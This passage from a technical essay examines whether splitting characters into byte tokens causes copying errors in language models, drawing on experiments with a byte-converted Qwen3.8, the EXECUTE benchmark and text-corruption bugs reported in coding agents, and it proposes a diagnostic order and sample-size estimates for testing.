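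Attention patterns don't prove that those places hold enough information. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the model's internal vectors over groups of about four bytes and made seven of its 28 layers use only the averages. Performance on several tasks stayed close to normal. The same change badly damaged the model that uses ordinary tokens, where each vector already represents a longer piece of text.

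This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' finding that concept-level heads copy whole words. It may not extend to split characters in unfamiliar names, because all of these experiments used meaningful words. Wang and colleagues' model was also helped by byte embeddings that included information about nearby bytes, which the embeddings in models such as Llama and Qwen lack.

Models can also cope with input that is split into more tokens than usual. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance when every character of its input was a separate token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes this kind of robustness to models reassembling words internally. The evidence comes from question answering, where a model can succeed without reproducing the text exactly.

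### Longer matches and harmless repeats

The calculation for Devanagari also depends heavily on the five-token limit. Three more tokens add another whole character to the match and cut the number of false matches by a factor of 128:

| Tokens matched before a final byte | False matches expected in 300 characters |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.009 |
| 11 | 0.00007 |

Large models may well match longer sequences, since the five-token limit comes from one small model whose design may have imposed it. A model trained on bytes would constantly encounter five-byte sequences with several possible continuations, so its training should favour longer matches. Positional retrieval would avoid the problem, and Guo and colleagues showed that a small transformer can learn it.

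Some repeated bytes make copying easier. For example, a model can copy the byte E0 correctly from almost any Devanagari letter in the source. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested small byte models with a built-in option to copy earlier tokens. These models copied at least as much as similar models with ordinary tokens, which the paper attributes to how often bytes repeat. But the option did not improve their predictions, and finding the right byte somewhere in a text is much easier than finding the right place to copy from.

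### Converting Qwen3.8 to single bytes

Comparing two separately trained models would leave many possible causes for a difference in copying. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by converting an existing model, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters. They did so in two steps:

1. They cut the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. The original vocabulary already had a token for each of the 256 bytes, so they kept those embeddings, along with special symbols and some unused places, and deleted every token that came from a merge.
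2. They continued training the whole model on 4.77 gigabytes of text. It first practised with a dictionary of characters, a dictionary of words and general dialogue, then with Wikipedia articles mixed with more dialogue and dictionary entries.

The 64 layers between input and output kept their structure and started from the original weights. The converted model takes a separate step for every byte. *Bolmo* (2025), an earlier family of converted models, instead combines bytes into larger units before the main network processes them, according to Zhang and colleagues.

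The model's ability to predict new English text returned to its original level within the first 100 training steps, but its ability to predict Chinese took nearly all of training to recover. The original model had mostly treated Chinese characters as whole tokens, so it had to learn their bytes almost from scratch.

### Reciting 12,126 characters

Both models then had to copy the 12,126 characters in the training dictionary, 8,105 standard and 4,021 traditional. Zhang and colleagues divided them into 607 groups of up to 20 and asked for exact copies, using greedy decoding without a reasoning phase. Each model copied the list once in dictionary order and once in shuffled groups, 24,252 characters in total.

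| | Original Qwen3.8 | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong characters | 3 | 1 |
| Missing characters | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid bytes | 0 | 0 |

All four errors replaced a character with one that looked similar. The original model once wrote 汩 (E6 B1 A9) for 汨 (E6 B1 A8). The two differ only in their last byte, but that does not prove that a split caused the error. The tokenizer may well keep 汨 whole, since it occurs in the name of Miluo, a city in Hunan, and the model may have confused two similar tokens. The byte model replaced 欽 with a look-alike from earlier in the same group. It may have copied from the wrong place, as we would expect from the matching argument, but this happened only once.

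The earlier example's error rate of 0.1% per byte would have produced about 73 wrong characters. The byte model copied only one character wrong, so that rate is far too high for this model and task.

Four errors are too few to show which model copies better. If both were equally accurate, a split of three to one or more uneven would occur 62.5% of the time. The result is some evidence against the idea that three times as many tokens cause three times as many errors. If they did, the byte model would make at most one of the four errors only about 5% of the time.

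### What the recitation test leaves open

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the 12,126 characters the original tokenizer splits. Their figure of 99.4% unsplit characters covers only ordinary text. The older Qwen 3 tokenizer allows a rough estimate. It keeps all 8,105 standard characters whole, but only 8,501 characters in the main Chinese block have their own token. It must therefore split most of the 4,021 traditional characters, or around 3,500 (29% of the list). Qwen3.8's larger vocabulary may split fewer.

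The test therefore compares characters that each take three tokens with a mixture of characters that take one token and characters that take two or more. If the estimate is roughly right, the original model also copied thousands of split characters almost without error.

The test also gave the byte model two advantages. Its training had included every character on the list, so the result does not show how it would handle unfamiliar ones. Its server masked invalid bytes, so the absence of invalid bytes in the output is evidence only about the original model.

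The larger gap is that the test hardly covered ambiguous matches. Each character appeared once per pass, so no group repeated a character. The first two bytes of a character in the main Chinese block also have 328 possible values, compared with two in Devanagari. Even a model that matched only five bytes would almost never have found a false match in a list of 20 characters. The result is good evidence that extra tokens need not cause errors, but it does not show whether shared first bytes cause them in a long Hindi text.

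Qwen3.8 also uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of earlier text. The results may therefore not carry over exactly to standard transformers, which use attention in every layer.

### Copying a language the model can no longer use

Zhang and colleagues also asked both models to copy one sentence in each of 22 languages. The byte model was trained only on Chinese and English during its conversion, so it had little practice writing most of the other languages as bytes. It still copied all 22 sentences correctly, with and without reasoning. The original model copied all 22 without reasoning, but with reasoning it repeated tone marks in the Thai sentence and copied only 21 correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to the boundaries between Thai tokens.

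The byte model could still copy text in these languages, but it did much worse when it had to produce the text itself. Without reasoning, it answered a simple question, such as the name of a capital city, correctly in 13 languages, compared with 22 for the original model. In Hindi, it gave the capital of India as "Hindi".

One sentence per language is a very small sample, and the scoring ignored differences that Unicode normalization removes. But the sentences included scripts such as Devanagari and Thai, whose characters share their first bytes, so they are a closer test of the matching problem than the Chinese lists.

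### Editing characters

If three tokens per character made copying unreliable, the byte model should also have trouble with edits, because it must reproduce every character that it does not change. Instead, it usually did better than the original. These are scores without reasoning:

| Task | Original Qwen3.8 | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Spell out a Chinese word | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a character in Chinese | 65.5% | 99.5% |
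| Swap two characters in Chinese | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Write a Chinese text backwards | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| Replace a letter in English | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Find a Chinese character with the same sound | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| Count the strokes in a Chinese character | 63.0% | 47.0% |

The Chinese edits are more relevant here than the English result, which doesn't test split characters because each English letter is a single byte. In the Chinese insertion task, the byte model made only one mistake in 200 questions, even though it had to write three bytes for almost every character.

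Some of the improvement may come from the extra practice with characters rather than from the byte tokens. The improvement also nearly disappeared when both models could reason before answering. On one set of English tasks, the original then averaged 89.4% and the byte version 91.2%. The last two tasks in the table require knowledge about characters that is not in the prompt, so the losses there are failures of recall.

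### Scripts that models read mostly as bytes

A converted model has had unusually thorough practice with bytes. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) instead tested ordinary models on text that their tokenizers split heavily. The benchmark has twelve main tasks, such as spelling out a word or inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping characters or words. Each prompt contains four worked examples.

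One of the languages was Amharic, written in the Ge'ez script. Edman and colleagues say most of its characters take three tokens each, although the average over five tokenizers is about 2.1 tokens per character. They also tested Tamazight in Tifinagh and Santali in Ol Chiki, with averages of about 2.0 and 2.4.

For comparison, they changed English in two ways. In one version, a cipher replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character. In the other, the text kept its normal letters, but the model received each one as a separate byte token. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters:

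| Text | Spell out a word | Insert a character | Insert a word | Average of all 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, normal tokens | 99.5% | 13.5% | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| English, one byte per token | 85.0% | 20.9% | 1.4% | 39.4% |
| English in Amharic characters | 100% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Amharic | 96.3% | 97.8% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Tamazight | 100% | 97.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Santali | 97.6% | 98.2% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

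The model did best on the text it presumably knew least. Edman and colleagues suggest that the model tends to write real words and grammatical sentences, which interferes when a task requires a nonsense word. This tendency is weaker in a language it hardly knows.

Inserting a word also requires the model to copy the rest of the sentence. Llama 3.3 did this correctly in more than 90% of cases in all three languages, so split characters did not stop it from copying short sentences. The remaining errors could come from the copying or the insertion.

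Other models had much more trouble with Amharic than Llama 3.1 8B, which spelled out 98.6% of Amharic words correctly. Qwen2.5 7B spelled out only 0.9% of them correctly, compared with 94.7% of English words. Both models use byte-level BPE, so this type of tokenizer cannot explain the difference by itself.

Qwen2.5 7B could usually copy Amharic words. It replaced words correctly in 79.2% of sentences and deleted them correctly in 70.0%, and both tasks require it to reproduce the remaining words. It seems to struggle mainly with splitting words into letters. To put spaces between the letters, the model may have to write different tokens from those in the prompt, especially if some tokens contain parts of two letters. Edman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

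### Number of tokens or familiarity?

Across these experiments, familiarity with a token sequence explains the results better than the number of tokens. Llama 3.3 did far better on English in Amharic characters than on English in single bytes, even though the Amharic version needs more tokens. The tokens within each Amharic character appear in their usual order, whereas the tokenizer would almost never split ordinary English words into single letters. Edman and colleagues report that the model sometimes responded with random capitals, extra spaces or endless repetition.

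The test with unfamiliar pairs of partial tokens points the same way, since most models copied the same strings better in more tokens.

The results for the byte version of Qwen3.8 only partly support the idea that practice matters. It copied Chinese accurately, which fits that idea, but it also copied text in languages that it had hardly practised in bytes. Learning to write two languages as bytes may have been enough for it to copy short sentences in others.

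The fourteen models released with *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) could provide a better comparison, because they have different tokenizers but the same architecture, training data, training budget and initialization. A tester could ask every model to copy the same invented strings, containing characters that some of the tokenizers split and others keep whole. The results would show whether splitting matters but might not show why, because a model whose tokenizer splits only rare characters also gets little practice with the resulting pieces.

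To separate the causes, researchers could train small transformers on the same text in an invented alphabet of 128 letters. One group would receive each letter as a single token. A second would receive three tokens per letter, with no token shared between letters. A third would also receive three, but letters would share their first tokens, as in Devanagari. Each group would include models with different amounts of training, and some letters would be much rarer than others.

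| Cause of the errors | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Both three-token versions make more errors than the single-token version. |
| Shared first tokens | Only the version with shared tokens does worse, and the gap grows with the length of the source. |
| Lack of practice | Errors are concentrated on rare letters and decline with more training in every version. |

The test strings would have to be hard enough to produce many errors. Some should be hundreds or thousands of letters long and contain short sequences that recur before different letters, because ambiguous matches would appear in such strings.

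## Finding the cause of a corrupted copy

A wrong character in a finished file may come from the model, or from the software that prepares the prompt, decodes the tokens or saves the result. In 2026, users of coding agents (programs that let a model edit files and run commands) reported several kinds of damage to Korean, Japanese and Chinese text. In the cases where developers have explained the cause in detail, it was a software error.

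### Damage in coding agents

| Program | Damage | Status of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, from Google | An edit landed on the wrong lines and cut 性 between its bytes | Unconfirmed; Google's staff could not reproduce it |
| Cursor, when saving files | Files used a regional encoding instead of UTF-8 | Cursor's staff confirmed it |
| Cursor, in replies from its Composer models | � in Korean, Japanese and Chinese text | Cursor's staff located it on the server but gave no exact cause |
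| Kilo Code | Characters broke while the program decoded a stream | The developers fixed it |
| Claude Code, with the model Sonnet 5 | Tool calls contained valid but wrong Korean syllables | A user reproduced it; Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed it |

The Antigravity report is *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, by a user named manteins. The instruction was to replace lines 264 to 275 of a Japanese file, but the change began at line 101. The edit cut the character 性 (bytes E6 80 A7) partway through and left a � in front of the new text. The same tool failed with three models from two companies, while another tool, write_to_file, never did. The broken bytes belonged to old text that the model was not supposed to rewrite, so a wrong output token is an unlikely cause.

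A mix-up between characters and bytes would fit the line numbers. Most Japanese characters take three bytes. If the tool found line 264 by counting characters and then moved forward by that many bytes, it would stop a little over a third of the way there, usually inside a character. Line 101 is 38% of the way to line 264. In English text the two counts are the same, so the bug would not appear. However, this mix-up should also make the first edit of a session fail, whereas manteins reported failures in later edits.

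Cursor staff confirmed in a forum thread, *Why do files generated by Cursor constantly have encoding issues?*, that two of the agent's tools can save non-English text in the wrong encoding. On Chinese Windows, the tools use GBK, an older encoding for Chinese. The character 中 is E4 B8 AD in UTF-8 but D6 D0 in GBK, and a program that reads D6 D0 as UTF-8 shows two � symbols. Opening the file as GBK recovers the text unless someone has already saved the � symbols over it.

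Cursor's other problem appeared in April 2026. The thread *Cursor-agent CLI* shows a short reply in Traditional Chinese with � already in the structured data that the program returned, so the terminal and its font were not the cause. Staff answered that the model's response was already damaged because Cursor had routed some requests to models that mishandle non-Latin text. Either the model generated invalid bytes or the server decoded valid ones incorrectly.

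The reply contains 繁�明, where 繁體中文說明 ("explain in Traditional Chinese") would make sense, so one � seems to replace four characters. Decoding tokens one at a time breaks characters but does not delete whole ones, so some bytes probably also went missing, unless the forum post itself lost text.

In *[BUG]Korean characters broken (encoding issue) in Composer/Agent*, one user suspected that the model was writing Korean in decomposed form (NFD). Decomposed Korean consists of valid code points, so it cannot explain the �. Another user found that version 3.1.10 improved the text in the chat window, but saved files stayed damaged. These could be two separate faults with the same symptom, one in the replies and one in the file-writing tools. Most of these users had asked for new text rather than a copy, so their reports are weak evidence of how well the models copy.

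Software can also corrupt text before the model receives it. Kilo Code's release notes, *Kilo-Org/kilocode v7.0.44*, list a fix for characters that arrived in pieces. The fix gave a command's normal output stream and its error stream separate decoders. A shared decoder can combine part of a character from one stream with unrelated bytes from the other, producing a �. If the model then copies that �, it has copied its prompt correctly.

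Software can also corrupt characters this way without a language model. *CLI*, a report about the note-taking program Obsidian, describes a command that saved a 7,950-byte file correctly but put � into an 8,000-byte one, at the same positions every time. The size threshold and fixed positions are strong evidence that the cause is software that cuts text into blocks.

### Escape sequences with wrong digits

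Tool calls are usually written in JSON, a text format for structured data. In JSON, a Korean syllable can appear directly or as an escape sequence, \u followed by four hexadecimal digits, so 점검 ("inspection") can appear as \uC810\uAC80.

Aident AI's *Claude Code Korean Text Corrupted?* describes an August 2026 report that Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote such escapes and got the digits wrong. In the reporter's experiment, all 45 runs that used escapes contained corrupted Korean. Telling the model never to use escapes stopped these errors in the tested workflow, although a rarer kind of substitution remained. This is a second-hand account from a company that sells tools for coding agents, but the experiment is strong evidence that the escapes caused most of the corruption.

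The results look like Korean because of how Unicode is laid out. Of the 60 ways to change one digit of C810, 46 give another Korean syllable. For example, changing the last digit to 1 gives 접 and changing the second digit to 9 gives 줐, and the JSON parser accepts both.

The escape consists only of ASCII characters, so the error does not come from splitting characters into bytes. Even if 점 is in the prompt, the digits C810 are not, so the model has to recall or work out the code point. The parser has already removed the escape from the saved session, which may contain only the wrong syllable, so an investigator needs the raw tool call to see the escape.

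Escapes can also appear in the source. In *Massive Token Overestimation in Multiple Tool Calls due to Internal Unicode Escaping*, a user compared three tool calls containing English with three containing Korean. The token count rose from 3,283 to 39,325 on GPT-5.2 but barely changed on Grok 4. The user concluded that OpenAI's servers had converted the Korean to escapes. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this, but if the user is right, a model asked to copy that text would first have to convert the digits in the escapes back into Korean syllables.

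Most emoji have code points too large for JSON's four-digit escapes, so JSON writes them as two escapes. The compass 🧭, for example, becomes \uD83E\uDDED. *Claude Code "400*, a programmer's repair guide, describes a failure that occurs when software cuts a long tool result between the two halves. The service rejects the leftover half, and every later request fails too because the program resends the conversation on every turn. Deleting only code points from D800 to DFFF repairs the transcript without changing intact emoji.

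### A diagnostic order

Suppose an agent has to copy the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे, into a file, but the file contains अग्निमीले. The letter ळ (E0 A4 B3) has become ल (E0 A4 B2), which is far more common in Hindi. The tokenizer in this example splits both letters after E0 A4. The model may have chosen the wrong last byte or written a more familiar spelling, or the software may have caused the error. The results below are invented.

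| Step | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the token numbers of the prompt and the output | The prompt has E0 A4, B3; the output has E0 A4, B2 | Damage to the source before the model received it |
| 2. Decode all output tokens at once | अग्निमीले | A streaming fault as the source of the wrong letter |
| 3. Compare bytes with the source, then compare normalized text | Both comparisons find a difference | Two equivalent encodings of the same text |
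| 4. Inspect the saved file's bytes | They match the result of step 2 | Damage during saving |
| 5. Repeat with the source cut at character boundaries | The error remains | Tokens that cross character boundaries as a necessary cause |
| 6. Compare the probabilities of the correct and the written token | B3 has 25%, B2 has 70% | An unlucky random draw |
| 7. Substitute letters of similar frequency that have their own tokens | The model changes them about as often | Splitting as a necessary cause |

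Step 1 requires saving the model's output tokens, because tokenizing saved text again may produce different ones. If a service returns only text, as many online services do, an investigator can still request the same answer with and without streaming. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the doubled characters disappeared without streaming, which showed that the model had not caused them.

Wrong tokens may not be the model's fault, because software can change the model's scores before picking a token, as the delayed UTF-8 mask did in Zhang and colleagues' byte model. If step 2 gives invalid text, the next test should run without masks or other restrictions on the output.

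In step 3, identical bytes mean the copy is exact, whatever the screen shows. Skovoroda noted that the WebKit decoding bug did not affect signatures or hashes, short codes that programs compute from a file's bytes. If two files have the same hash but look different, the problem is in how a program displays them.

Step 4 requires a tool that shows the file's bytes in hexadecimal, because a text editor may guess the encoding or silently repair the file. If the output tokens are right but the file is wrong, the investigator can save the same text with a short script. If the script produces a correct file, the agent's writing tool probably caused the corruption.

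Step 5 requires a model that accepts token numbers as input. In cl100k_base, one token in the *Rigveda* line joins the vowel-silencing sign to the first two bytes of न. The new version separates them but still splits ळ into two tokens, E0 A4 and B3, so that split could still be the cause if the error persists. If the error disappears, the mixed tokens are the likely cause, as they seem to have been for most models on Jang and colleagues' strings.

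In step 6, the investigator gives the model the original prompt and the copy up to E0 A4, then reads the probabilities of B3 and B2. This comparison is a single-token version of the one in *Beyond Perplexity*, so length differences cannot affect it. If B3 had been more probable, the wrong letter would have come from random sampling or from software that altered the scores.

Repeating step 6 without the source shows how much the source helped. Suppose B3 then has a probability of 2% and B2 has 90%. The source has raised the odds of the right letter against the wrong one from 1 to 45 to about 1 to 3, a factor of 16. The model was using the source, but not strongly enough to overcome what it had learned in training.

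Step 7 is the hardest to do well because few rare letters have their own token. One substitution is weak evidence, so a fair test needs many letters in the same positions. In the example, the errors continue with letters that are whole tokens, so the cause could still be the letter's rarity or the influence of familiar spellings. Putting ळ into invented words would distinguish between the two. If the model copied ळ correctly in those words, a remembered spelling of the verse would be the better explanation.

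### How many characters a test needs

An error that happened once may not happen again when the task is rerun. Zhang and colleagues found that the original Qwen3.8 repeated itself in 2 of 10 samples on a long Chinese task, but in none when they drew only 3. They recommend drawing at least ten samples and reporting how many fail.

Copying errors can be very rare. In the recitation test, Qwen3.8 got 3 of 24,252 characters wrong, or about 1 in 8,100. At this rate, collecting 100 errors takes about 800,000 characters, or 40,000 prompts of 20 characters each. This estimate is rough because three errors, if they are independent, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 39,000. Collecting 100 errors could therefore take anywhere from about 280,000 to 3.9 million characters.

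A quick check will usually miss such errors:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is a test of 1,000 characters to contain an error, at 1 in 8,100? | About 12% |
| If 1,000 characters contain no error, how high could the rate still be? | Up to about 0.3%, with 95% confidence |
| How much text does it take to detect that one model makes twice as many errors as another, if the better one makes 1 in 8,100? | About 190,000 characters per model, for an 80% chance of a significant result |

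With greedy decoding, running the same prompt again does not help, so the text has to change. Shuffling the source, as in the recitation test, shows whether an error occurs wherever a character appears or depends on the characters around it.

Errors can also come in clusters. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes copying a list as a task in which the model must keep updating an internal "cursor". If the model loses its place and skips one item, the later items no longer line up with the source. A tester should therefore align the copy with the source before comparing them, so that the skip counts as one error.

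### Tests with more difficult text

Testers can collect errors faster by filling the source with text that is likely to cause them. Rare characters test the effect of seeing a character rarely in training, and characters with the same opening bytes test whether the model mixes up the remaining bytes. Near-duplicate names test whether it copies from the right place in the source.

These tests can be combined, for example with the Korean names 김민서 and 김민석, which differ only in the last byte (서 is EC 84 9C and 석 is EC 84 9D). If a list contains both and the model writes 김민석 for 김민서, it may have chosen a wrong byte or copied the wrong name. Replacing 김민석 in the list with 김민준 helps distinguish these causes, because 준 (EC A4 80) shares only its first byte with 서. If the model now writes 김민준, it probably copied from the wrong entry. If it still writes 김민석, which is no longer in the list, a wrong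 byte or a preference learned in training is more likely.

The error rate on such a test does not describe ordinary use. Suppose a model miscopies 1 in 500 rare characters and 1 in 100,000 common ones:

| Text | Share of rare characters | Overall error rate | Characters needed for 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched test | 50% | 1 in 995 | about 100,000 |
| Ordinary text | 0.6% | 1 in 46,000 | about 4.6 million |

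The test needs 46 times less text because its error rate is 46 times higher. A tester who knows the share *s* of rare characters in a certain kind of document can convert the results:

overall error rate = *s* × (rate for rare characters) + (1 − *s*) × (rate for common characters)

But the enriched test measures the error rate for common characters very poorly. Its 100,000 characters would contain about 100 errors in rare characters and, on average, half an error in common ones. In ordinary text, common characters would account for 45% of all errors because they appear so often. An accurate estimate of the overall error rate therefore also needs a large sample of ordinary text.

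The formula also assumes that a character is equally hard to copy wherever it appears. Near-duplicate names break this assumption because the difficulty comes from what else is in the prompt. To estimate how often such names cause errors in practice, a tester would need to know how often real documents contain these pairs, how similar the two names are, and how far apart they appear.

The recitation test overrepresented rare characters because it gave each one the same weight as 的, the most common character in Chinese. Its error rate is therefore not an estimate for ordinary Chinese text.

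In *Beyond Perplexity*, the model learned to produce valid Japanese characters sooner than Chinese or Korean ones, but the difference may reflect the choice of test characters rather than the language. The Japanese test set had only 36 characters, mostly from the syllabic kana scripts, whose bytes follow a regular pattern. The Chinese and Korean sets had 256 each and covered a much wider range of bytes.
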